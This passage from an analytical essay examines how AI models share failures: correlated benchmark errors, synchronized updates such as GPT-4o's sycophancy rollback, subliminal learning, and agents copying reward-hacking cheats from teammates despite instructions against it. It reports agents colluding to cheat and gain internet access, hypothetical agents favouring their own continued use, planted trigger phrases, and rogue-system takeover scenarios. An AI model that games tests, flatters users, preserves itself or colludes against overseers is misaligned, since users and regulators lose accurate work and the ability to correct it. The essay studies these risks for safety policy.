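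Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern. Suppose that 3% of the official answers are wrong and that each model independently errs on 5% of questions. Each model would score about 92%, as the three leading models did. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.33, even though the models shared no defect, because they would agree on right answers that the key marks as wrong. The key accounts for a larger share of apparent errors as models become more accurate, which may explain some of the rise in similarity that Kim and Goel found among better models.

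A higher correlation does not necessarily mean more joint failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both fail as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates. With Hossain and colleagues' figures, two of the small models both fail in about 16% of cases and two of the three leading models in about 5%, because the leading models make far fewer errors. But when one leading model errs, a second one repeats the error about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the small models. The leading models are safer overall but worse at catching each other's mistakes.

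Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They used 15 open models, or simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, to judge whether statements were true. With one type of classifier, pairing across families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than which family they came from.

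Mixing strong and weak models increases independence, as the row with eleven models shows, but it can lower accuracy. A majority vote among those eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among GPT, Claude and Grok. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The 15 models were diverse enough that at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not turn that diversity into higher accuracy.

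### Forecasts

Events settle forecasts, so scoring them does not depend on an exam writer's answer key. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (May 2026), Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was one if the event happened and zero if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts their correlation with figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

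The 0.77 correlation is much weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. If half the events happened, two forecasters who ignored the questions and independently picked random numbers between 0% and 100% would have errors that correlate at 0.75. To show that AI models are unusually alike, Spiro would have needed to calculate the same statistic for individual people on the same questions.

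All three models in Spiro's study overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. The models may have picked up some of their biases from people. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters on Metaculus tended to err in the same subject areas as the models later did, although Spiro could compare only five areas. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had since spread to human forecasters, but the test was too weak to rule this out.

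*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) offers a more useful comparison because it applies the same measure to two sets of events. It correlates the squared errors of six models, four Claude and two Qwen. The average correlation was 0.42 for events before the models' training data ended and 0.62 for later events, and it rose both within each company's models and between the two companies' models. The likely reason is that models forecasting unfamiliar events all rely on how often such events usually happen, so they miss the same surprises. This is a sensible way to forecast, but it means models may be least independent in situations none of them has seen before.

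### Answers with no right or wrong

When a request has no correct answer, such as a request for a metaphor, difficulty cannot explain why models respond alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 such requests from real conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with 50 answers per model to each request. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. The researchers measured similarity in meaning with software that turned each answer into a list of numbers, and then compared the lists. Answers to the same request from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers picked at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

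Random pairs are a weak comparison because answers to different requests usually differ in both topic and ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above the original paper's threshold of 0.8. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

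Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the original description of the time metaphors as forming two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. But in their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Neither group asked people for metaphors, and people might well say "river" too. Changing the prompt made the models' answers more varied, which suggests that the sameness is partly a default that users can override. A shared default is harmless in poetry, but less so if the models also all tend to, for example, reassure patients.

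### What exam questions miss

The most dangerous failures may be too rare to appear in a benchmark. If a model does something harmful once in a million requests, it has only about a 1.4% chance of doing so at least once in a test as long as Helm.

Even a long test can mislead if researchers report only the average correlation between pairs. Suppose three models each fail on 10 questions out of 100, and every pair has one failure in common. That is what independence predicts, so the correlation is zero. But the shared failure could be the same question for all three models, or a different question for each pair, in which case at least one model is always right. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations cannot distinguish these cases. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 (5.2%), more than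 twice the share that a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, and some of those problems may just have been very hard, but a regulator who wants to avoid simultaneous failure should directly count how often all the models fail together.

Benchmark questions are also usually free of errors, but in practice several models may rely on the same faulty record. In a follow-up study, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), Zinner gave eight AI systems corrupted data to repair. When all eight received the same corruption instead of separately drawn ones, the average failure rate rose only from 59.2% to 59.9%, but the share of cases in which all eight failed rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. The study departed from its planned analysis and did not meet its own standard for confirmation, so it is only weak evidence that a shared input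 can cause joint failures that are not visible in the average.

Exam answers also reveal very little about goals. In the earlier example of selective drift, half the agents put their own continued use first in 10% of tasks and the other half did so in 30%. The two groups could give identical answers to every question on Helm, because a multiple-choice exam gives an agent no chance to talk a customer out of switching to a better product. A regulator who saw this agreement might wrongly conclude that selection had no variation to act on.

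It is just as easy to mistake two models for a diverse pair because their exam scores are very different. If a developer's small and large models learned from the same data, and someone had planted a phrase in those data that makes a model ignore its instructions, the same phrase might work on both, however different their scores.

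## How one flaw, or one repair, reaches every copy

A flaw that twenty models share does little harm if developers repair it within an hour, but a great deal if they take a year. How the flaw reached the models also matters, because a repair often has to reach them the same way.

### Synchronized updates

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that it had also supported delusions. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The company began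 to withdraw the update on 28 April, and by 2 May users had an earlier version back.

This required no selection among models. OpenAI changed every copy, which counts as transmission in the Price equation, and the rollback worked the same way. Both were fast because the copies were identical and ran on OpenAI's own servers. The rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice, and it was possible only because a better version existed. Willison (2025) points out that this model had received five major updates since its launch. Each could have introduced a mistake for everyone at once.

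The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 did not involve AI, but it better shows how slow a repair can be. CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' own computers and receives frequent updates. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent out a file that crashed Windows machines. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that this was under 1% of all Windows machines, but some were in hospitals and airlines, and the disruption was severe.

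Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but the others crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to fix many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that about 99% of its Windows sensors (the copies of its software on customers' machines) were online by the afternoon of 29 July, nearly eleven days after the faulty file went out. That percentage includes machines that never crashed, so recovery among those that did may have been less complete.

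The main difference is that a flattering chatbot does not stop its developer from replacing it, whereas CrowdStrike's mistake disabled the machines that needed the correction. An AI agent that manages a power company's computers could fail in either way.

CrowdStrike had released the file relying on tests from March, so one misleading test affected every customer. Diversity offered some protection. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* explains that machines running Linux or macOS do not use the file and kept working. A hospital with a mix of systems could have kept some working, provided the important ones did not all run Windows.

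### Inheritance from a shared base

A trait can also pass from one model to others that learn from its output. One example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned an animal.

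Cloud and colleagues found that this happened mainly when the teacher and the student came from the same base model. If developers train models built from the same base on one another's output, an unwanted habit could therefore spread through data that look harmless even to an inspector who reads every line. A model with a different base would be much less likely to pick up the habit.

However, Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It disappeared when they retrained all of the student's parameters instead of a small add-on called LoRA, which takes less compute to train. They never saw it in Llama 3.1. It also depended on whether the test used the same instructions as the student's training. One Qwen student, trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with those instructions, but in 0.9% when the test instructions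 called it Qwen. The effect also occurs in some of OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not investigate the cause because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning works.

A trait this fragile is unlikely to spread through a whole population by accident. But inspectors could also overlook it, because a test with the wrong instructions would have missed the wolves.

Ordinary inheritance of flaws is probably a greater danger, because a developer who fine-tunes a model for a hospital may have no reason to look for mistakes in the base model. Corrupted training data can reach models from several companies if they train on the same collection. Attacks can also transfer from one model to another, so an attacker may not have to find a new weakness each time.

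### Imitation between agents

AI agents can pick up a habit from one another while they work, without any retraining. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents to report the error and forbade them to write code that just returned the answer the test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see when they would cheat anyway.

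When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In cases where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

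In another experiment, one agent in a network of 256 always cheated, and each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, even though the system did not mark anything as accepted.

The habit was easy to clear. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Operators may therefore be able to fix the problem quickly by wiping the agents' shared record and starting again. However, these were all programming problems with one faulty test, and habits could last longer in systems that save what agents learn.

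Vaid's experiments cannot show whether mixed teams are safer, because every live team consisted of copies of one model, gpt-5.6-luna. The 94% figure also comes from that model. When Vaid showed the accepted cheat to other models, their responses differed greatly. GPT-4.1 usually copied it, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether cheating crosses from one model to another. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, in a way that led it to cheat, and showed ten of its programs to each of 14 models that had not had this training. These are some of the results:

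| Model that saw the programs | Share of its own programs that cheated |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (without the training) | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |

Kinship did not predict which models would copy the cheating. The cheating model's closest relative hardly ever copied it, while models from Anthropic and Google often did. Hu and colleagues note that a model may fail to copy a cheat because it lacks the skill, which may be why the small Qwen model scored so low. The table overstates GPT-5.5's resistance. When it could try again after failing a test, it eventually cheated about 25% of the time.

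Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat will spread. Suppose each agent sees k examples of accepted work. Let θ be the probability that it cheats if exactly one of them is a cheat, and u the probability that it produces acceptable work if none is. While cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of accepted work by about

R = kθ/u

If agents see five examples, copy a single cheat 10% of the time and succeed honestly 80% of the time, R is 0.63 and the cheat dies out. On harder tasks, where they succeed honestly only 30% of the time, R is 1.67 and the cheat spreads, because there are fewer honest solutions to displace it.

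Suppose that half the agents on the harder tasks belong to a model that never copies the cheat but is otherwise just as capable. R falls by half, to 0.83, and the cheat dies out. In principle, a mixed team can therefore stop a cheat that would spread through a team of susceptible copies. A team made up entirely of the resistant model would do better still, but building one requires knowing which model is resistant. The evidence on that is contradictory so far. Anthropic's model was the most resistant in Vaid's experiments, but an earlier Anthropic model copied the most in Hu's.

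Experiments with real mixed teams are less encouraging than this arithmetic. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents wrote code, assessed job applicants and reviewed scientific papers. Teamwork reduced the total number of security flaws in the code but made particular flaws more common. In hiring, removing an agent that the researchers had told to be biased did not fix the problem, because the other agents remained biased. Teams that mixed models from different developers had the same problems, which Ganesh and colleagues attribute to blind spots the models share.

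*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found a small benefit from mixing models. By the formula for equivalent independent models, 30 agents from one model family counted as between 1.1 and 1.8 independent agents, depending on the test, and 30 from three families counted as between 1.3 and 2.2. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), false claims tended to spread even in a mixed team, with a reproduction number (the equivalent of R) of 1.08. This fell to 0.81 only with an added mechanism that adjusted how far agents trusted one another. Mixing models may help contain a flaw, but on this evidence it is a poor substitute for checking agents' work before other agents see it.

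### Suppliers out of sight

A bank might buy its customer service from one company and its fraud detection from another without knowing that both companies use the same AI model. A November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen covers this danger, among others. According to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), the report distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation means separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules, even if no provider has an outage.

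The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it is better evidence of what insurers worry about than of how often such failures happen. One of its examples is the CrowdStrike outage. It recommends that organisations trace their dependence on AI beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they could switch to an alternative during a disruption. The bank in the example would need information from the two companies to do either.

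Suppliers who publish their models create a different problem. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, and customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses.

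A downloaded model does not change when its supplier issues an update, so a company that uses one avoids bad updates but does not automatically receive repairs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into products that do not disclose its origin. Tracing these versions is much harder than finding a piece of equipment, and replacing them can take months. The chairmen compare this with Huawei's network equipment. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

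The chairmen's main concern is Chinese influence, and they want American companies to build a competing open model. An American model might reduce that influence, but it would not make modified copies easier to find. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw in a popular American open model, its developer could publish a corrected version within days but would still have no way to know who was using the old one.

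### One test and one patch

Identical copies are much easier to test. By Littlewood and colleagues' calculation, 46,000 trials without a failure are enough to confirm that one model fails less than once in 10,000 cases. If a regulator divided the same trials among twenty different models, it could confirm only that each fails less than once in 500.

Ordinary use also tests every copy of a model. If twenty hospitals use the same model and it misreads an X-ray in one of them, the other nineteen learn something about their own systems. They would learn very little from that error if each hospital used a different model, unless the models happened to share the flaw.

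This advantage depends on the copies working under similar conditions. In Vaid's experiments, copies of the same unchanged model cheated 7% of the time alone and 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. A regulator who had tested one agent alone would have seen only the first figure and approved the whole population. Regulators would therefore still need to test a single model with different instructions, memories and teammates, though this would take much less work than testing twenty models that way.

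One repair can also reach every copy, and it need not involve retraining. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that agents adopt and then urge on other agents, ranging from a harmless love of whales to the belief that AI should dominate humans. Models varied in how readily they adopted these ideas, but a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop ideas that could overcome the warning. Some warned agents also spread the repair by persuading others to delete an idea they had already adopted.

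Warnings were less reliable against cheating. When one cheat was visible but unlabelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 did so after one warning from an honest teammate, and two did so after a second warning. But once the system had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid concludes that warnings should reach a team before the system accepts any work. The agents' instructions had forbidden the cheat from the start, so giving every copy the same instruction helps only if the copies follow it.

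### When repair is faster than harm

The value of a fast repair depends on how quickly a flaw does damage. Suppose hospitals send ten million requests a day to AI systems, and a flaw causes one harmful answer per million requests. Developers recognise the flaw only after seeing 50 harmful answers, then take two more days to correct it.

If every hospital uses the same model, it gives ten harmful answers a day. The developer recognises the flaw after five days and corrects it two days later, by which time it has caused 70 harmful answers. If the hospitals divide their requests equally among twenty models, each with a different but equally frequent flaw, each model gives one harmful answer every two days. Each developer needs 100 days to recognise the flaw in its model and two more to correct it. By then the twenty models have given 1,020 harmful answers in total.

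The hospitals could also use twenty modified versions of one base model, all of which inherited the same flaw. If the hospitals pool their reports, the developer of the base model can publish a correction after seven days. But suppose the owners of ten versions never install it.

| Arrangement | Harmful answers in the first year |
|---|---|
| One model | 70 |
| Twenty models, each with its own flaw | 1,020 |
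| Twenty versions of one model, ten of them never repaired | 1,860 |

The modified versions do worst because their flaw spreads as it would among identical copies, but twenty different owners each have to install the repair. They would still do worse than the twenty separate models even if only six owners failed to install it. Without a way to enforce repairs, allowing modified versions of a single base model could combine the main disadvantage of uniformity with that of diversity, even though a regulator might see it as a compromise between the two.

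Uniformity does better in this comparison because the flaw does its harm gradually, people notice it, and the developer can correct every copy. GPT-4o's flattery met these conditions reasonably well. Users noticed a sudden change in a product they used every day, and OpenAI could replace the model within days. They might not have noticed if the model had become slightly more flattering with every update. An agent that talks customers out of buying a better product may never produce 50 recognisable failures, so its developer would not know there was anything to repair. A second model could help here, because a customer who got different advice from it would have reason to ask why.

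The comparison also changes if a flaw does its worst before anyone can respond. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to manage admissions, and each can cope for a day without it. An outage that lasts an hour is then a nuisance even if it affects all of them. If repairs take ten days, as many did after the CrowdStrike update, a fault in a single shared model leaves all 1,000 hospitals in trouble for nine days, with none able to take the others' patients. With twenty models, a fault in one of them affects 50 hospitals, and the other 950 can help. The twenty models may well have more faults between them, but each is far easier to survive. (If the developer sends an update to a few hospitals first, a single model can have some of the same protection.)

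If a flaw's first serious failure is irreversible, the speed of repair hardly matters. A single model still has the advantage of more thorough testing before release, but if the tests miss the flaw, the only remaining protection is that some systems do not have it.

Repairs can also affect which models spread. Suppose a base model flatters people, its developer publishes a less flattering version, and customers prefer the old one. Companies that refuse the repair will keep more customers than companies that install it, and developers looking for a successful model to adapt will tend to choose an unrepaired version. Each new optional repair gives the market another chance to select this way. A developer that runs every copy itself can prevent this by withdrawing the old version, as OpenAI did, although it may lose some customers to a rival whose model still flatters them.

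## When more kinds of AI lower the risk, and when they raise it

A country that uses five AI models will have a model fail more often than a country that uses one, but it will much less often have all its models fail at once. Whether it is safer depends on how many models have to fail to cause a disaster.

Suppose each lineage has a 5% chance of failing badly over some period. If a single lineage does all the work, that is also the chance of a disaster. With five lineages, the chance varies enormously:

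| What causes a disaster | One lineage | Five lineages, independent failures | Five lineages, 40% of each one's failures from a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them fail | 5% | 0.00003% | 2.0% |
| Most of them fail (three or more) | 5% | 0.12% | 2.0% |
| Any one of them fails | 5% | 22.6% | 16.1% |

"All" applies to the loss of an essential service, such as card payments or hospital admissions. If four models stop working, the fifth can keep the service going, provided it has enough computing power to take over their work.

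When AI systems check other systems, the serious harm comes from losing most of the checkers. If five models vote by majority on whether to accept an agent's work, one faulty model does little harm, but three can approve anything.

More kinds of AI can raise the risk when any one system could do irreversible harm alone, for example by publishing instructions for making a dangerous virus. The other systems can't withdraw the instructions, even if they all behave well.

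The last column uses the highest β in the survey of machine components that Littlewood cites. Shared failures remove most of the protection in the first two rows. In the third row they help slightly, because when failures coincide, more periods have none.

The same model can fall under all three headings if a hospital uses it for admissions, a software company uses it to check code, and a laboratory lets it order chemicals. A regulator therefore has no reason to expect one number of lineages to suit every use.

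### When one developer's judgement is enough

If any one actor can cause a disaster alone, adding actors raises the risk even if they all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and cools the planet by releasing the particles.

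Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, each actor estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one. If the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, a single actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 29% with two actors, about 50% with four, and 97% with twenty.

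The actors could be AI developers, each deciding whether to publish a model that would speed up vaccine research but might also help someone make a weapon. They could also be AI agents, each deciding whether to take a drastic step on a user's behalf. The curse applies as soon as several actors can each go ahead alone, whereas selective drift needs several rounds of copying.

The same four actors would be much safer than one if they pooled their judgements. The average of four independent estimates would be positive only 2.3% of the time. Hendrycks used this effect, known from Condorcet's jury theorem, to argue that a varied group of AI systems makes better decisions. Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the other side of the theorem. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more accurate, but the highest becomes more exaggerated. Adding lineages therefore improves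 decisions if the average estimate determines what happens, but worsens them if the highest does.

Similar errors weaken both effects. If the four actors' errors had a correlation of 0.5, within the range found in tests of leading AI models, the chance that at least one goes ahead would fall from 50% to 37%, but the chance that their average estimate is positive would rise from 2.3% to 10%. Copies of one model that made identical estimates would go ahead 16% of the time, however many there were.

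The actors can also protect themselves by being more cautious. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, where good and bad actions are equally common, the best rule is to go ahead only if the estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four. If four actors followed that rule, the chance of somebody taking the harmful action above would drop from 50% to about 9%. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the curse is therefore not a flaw in collective action as such. However, to choose the right threshold, an actor has to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and an AI agent may have no idea.

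Another remedy is to let the group decide. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. A regulator could similarly require several AI lineages to agree before any of them takes an irreversible step. If five lineages have to approve, a harmful step gets through only if all five wrongly approve it. However, a single mistaken objection can block a good step. If each lineage independently makes such an objection 5% of the time, 22.6% of good steps will be blocked. When a step is irreversible, wrongly delaying it will usually do less harm than wrongly approving it.

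This remedy works only if everyone abides by the vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider a nation that wants a vote on whether to cool the planet but plans to go ahead whatever the result. A vote is even harder to enforce against a developer who has already published a powerful model, because anyone who downloaded it can also ignore the result.

The strongest objection is that people who defied general opinion have often done a lot of good, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some recklessness did them good.

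The objection seems right about leaks and scientific heresies, where a society can usually recover from a mistake. But history is a poor guide to actions that could kill everyone, because no past mistake has done so.

### The case for many models

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, thinks many AI models are safer than few. In a July 2026 essay, *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam contrasts a "Singleton" world, where safety depends on one extremely powerful AI system and the people who built it, with a "Plural" world, where nearly everyone has access to powerful AI. Naam argues that plural societies have proved more resilient, that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, and that fear of runaway AI is based largely on thought experiments. Naam therefore thinks those who want a singleton should have to produce extremely strong evidence.

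In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that wide access to AI gives defenders the tools to secure their own sites, and that developers should "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs." Both arguments concern dangers that other AI systems can limit. If attackers use one model to look for weaknesses in a bank's software, the bank can use another to find and fix them first. Similarly, a different model may reject bad code that the first one approved.

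Concentrated power can also be seen as a common cause of failure, because whoever controls the only approved model can change every copy. If that company or government becomes corrupt, twenty inspectors who all rely on its model will be little use. Naam grew up with family stories about dictatorship in Egypt, where he was born, and thinks that people from such backgrounds tend to fear the concentration of power more than its dispersion.

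Naam told his interviewer that he would change his mind if he came to believe that a single AI model could pose a significant risk of extinction on its own. In that case, any one failure would be a disaster. Naam and his opponents may therefore disagree more about what a single AI system could do than about the value of variety.

Some well-informed people think such systems could arrive soon. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, estimates a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows development. Overthrowing a government is not the same as causing extinction, and other AI systems might help defend the government. But if Christiano is even roughly right, a regulator can't treat Naam's exception as a remote possibility.

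A reader commenting on Naam's essay compares a variety of powerful AI models to "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". The comparison identifies a weakness in Naam's appeal to history, though it is unfair to most uses of AI. Naam points out that the printing press, the internet and mobile phones all did harm and still improved life overall, but no single printing press could have destroyed a city. Governments have tried hardest to stop the spread of technologies that can.

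Naam's two futures also leave out many of the options between them. In the interview, he calls competition among several developers that keep their models private "substantially better" than a single laboratory, and says that openly available models add a further benefit. Four or five licensed developers would provide much of the protection against monopoly that Naam wants. Open models would provide more, but they give an unlimited number of actors access to powerful AI, and each additional actor worsens the unilateralist's curse.

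### A coalition against a rogue system

Even if one AI system could do great harm alone, others might stop it in time. With Hendrycks's coalition of differing AI systems, a disaster would require most of the systems to fail, not just one. Hendrycks takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups avoid domination by banding together against anyone who tries to become too powerful, an arrangement he called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Weapons make this easier, because even a weak person with a gun can resist a strong one.

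By the earlier figures, a coalition of five equally powerful lineages that needs at least three sound members would lose 0.12% of the time. But Hendrycks warns that a coalition is useless if one member is stronger than all the others combined, and that power tends to be very uneven. Suppose one lineage has 60% of the computing power and the other four have 10% each. If the largest goes rogue, the others can't stop it, so the risk is 5%, the same as with a single lineage. If the largest has 40% and the others 15% each, it needs at least one ally, and the risk is about 0.9%. A regulator who wants a coalition should therefore consider market shares as well as the number of models.

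The coalition also has to act faster than the rogue system. It could cut off a system that was slowly acquiring money and computers, but probably not one that needed only a minute to publish something dangerous.

A more serious problem is that the members could collude against the people they are meant to protect. Hendrycks writes that a coalition removes some of the risk from a single agent but introduces systemic risks, though he finds it plausible that a group with differing goals would still be safer. In the example with five equal lineages, a 1% chance of collusion would raise the total risk from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Almost all of that risk would come from collusion, so adding more lineages would do little to reduce it.

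Collusion between AI agents has already been reported. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that name, describes groups of AI agents at OpenAI that coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet. Models from different developers might find it harder to coordinate, but the experiments on cheating showed that an agent can pick up a bad habit from an unrelated model.

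Hendrycks therefore wants humans to remain part of the coalition, but admits that this may be difficult because people will have little to offer very advanced AI systems. He suggests making the systems' survival depend on people, though he expects evolution to work against such arrangements. The coalition needs members that differ, but if they also compete to spread, those that ignore people may do best. That variety could then protect against one rogue system while leading to selective drift in all of them.

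### Nesting in the valley

Evolutionary theory also provides an argument for variety. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, imagine animals that can nest in a valley or on a plateau. When it is sunny, which happens 75% of the time, each animal in the valley has three offspring and each animal on the plateau has none. When it rains, the valley floods, so the animals there have no offspring and those on the plateau have three each.

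Nesting in the valley is the better choice for any one animal, but if they all nest there, the first rain kills them all. In Brennan and Lo's simulation, a population that always nested in the valley grew from 10 animals to nearly 16 million in 13 generations and died out in the fourteenth. A population whose members each nested in the valley with 75% probability had only 31,149 animals after 13 generations, but 174 million after 25.

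A single generation of complete loss wipes out the uniform population, however much it grew before. Its animals have more offspring on average, 2.25 compared with about 1.88, but that average combines rapid growth in most generations with complete loss in the others. An official who watched the first 13 generations would have thought the uniform population was doing far better.

If each nest had its own weather, every animal should choose the valley. About three quarters of the nests would succeed in each generation, and the population would keep growing. The case for variety therefore applies only to shared risks. All hospitals might as well use the most accurate AI model if its mistakes on different patients are unrelated, but if one faulty update could stop every copy, some hospitals should use something else, even if it is slightly less accurate.

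In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply the same model to AI and derive a formula for how much growth a lineage loses when it departs from the best mix. A small departure reduces growth only slightly. In the nesting example, a population with the best mix grows by about 71% per generation in the long run, and one with 90% in the valley still grows by about 56%. But a population with 99% in the valley shrinks by about 6% per generation, because so few animals survive each flood.

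AI systems could recover from a shared failure with a much smaller surviving minority than animals need, because software copies so quickly. If 1% of hospitals had a model that survived a failure, the others could in principle be using it within hours. They would need enough computers to run it and staff who knew how to switch. A regulator who keeps a second model for emergencies would have to pay for these too.

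The biological argument favours whatever helps the population survive, but a regulator wants hospitals to survive and may have to sacrifice some AI systems. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* notes that maximising long-run growth makes sense for a population of animals but suits only investors with one particular attitude to risk. A regulator who especially feared losing every hospital at once would want to hedge more than Brennan and Lo's animals do.

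Hedging does not necessarily lead to selective drift. Every animal in the most successful population inherits the same 75% probability of nesting in the valley. The animals behave differently, but the differences are not heritable, because the offspring of a valley nester are no more likely than the others to nest in the valley. Copies of one AI model could hedge similarly, for instance by using different procedures to check their work. This might help against an attack on one of the procedures, but not against a flaw in the model itself.

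### Safer banks and a riskier banking system

A bank that spreads its money over several assets lowers its own chance of failing. But if many banks spread their money in the same way, they can become more likely to fail together, because the same losses affect them all. *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studied this problem after the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

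Suppose each of two assets independently has an 8% chance of a moderate loss and a 2% chance of a severe one in any year. A bank that holds only one asset fails after either kind of loss. A bank that splits its money equally between them survives one moderate loss, but not two moderate losses or one severe loss.

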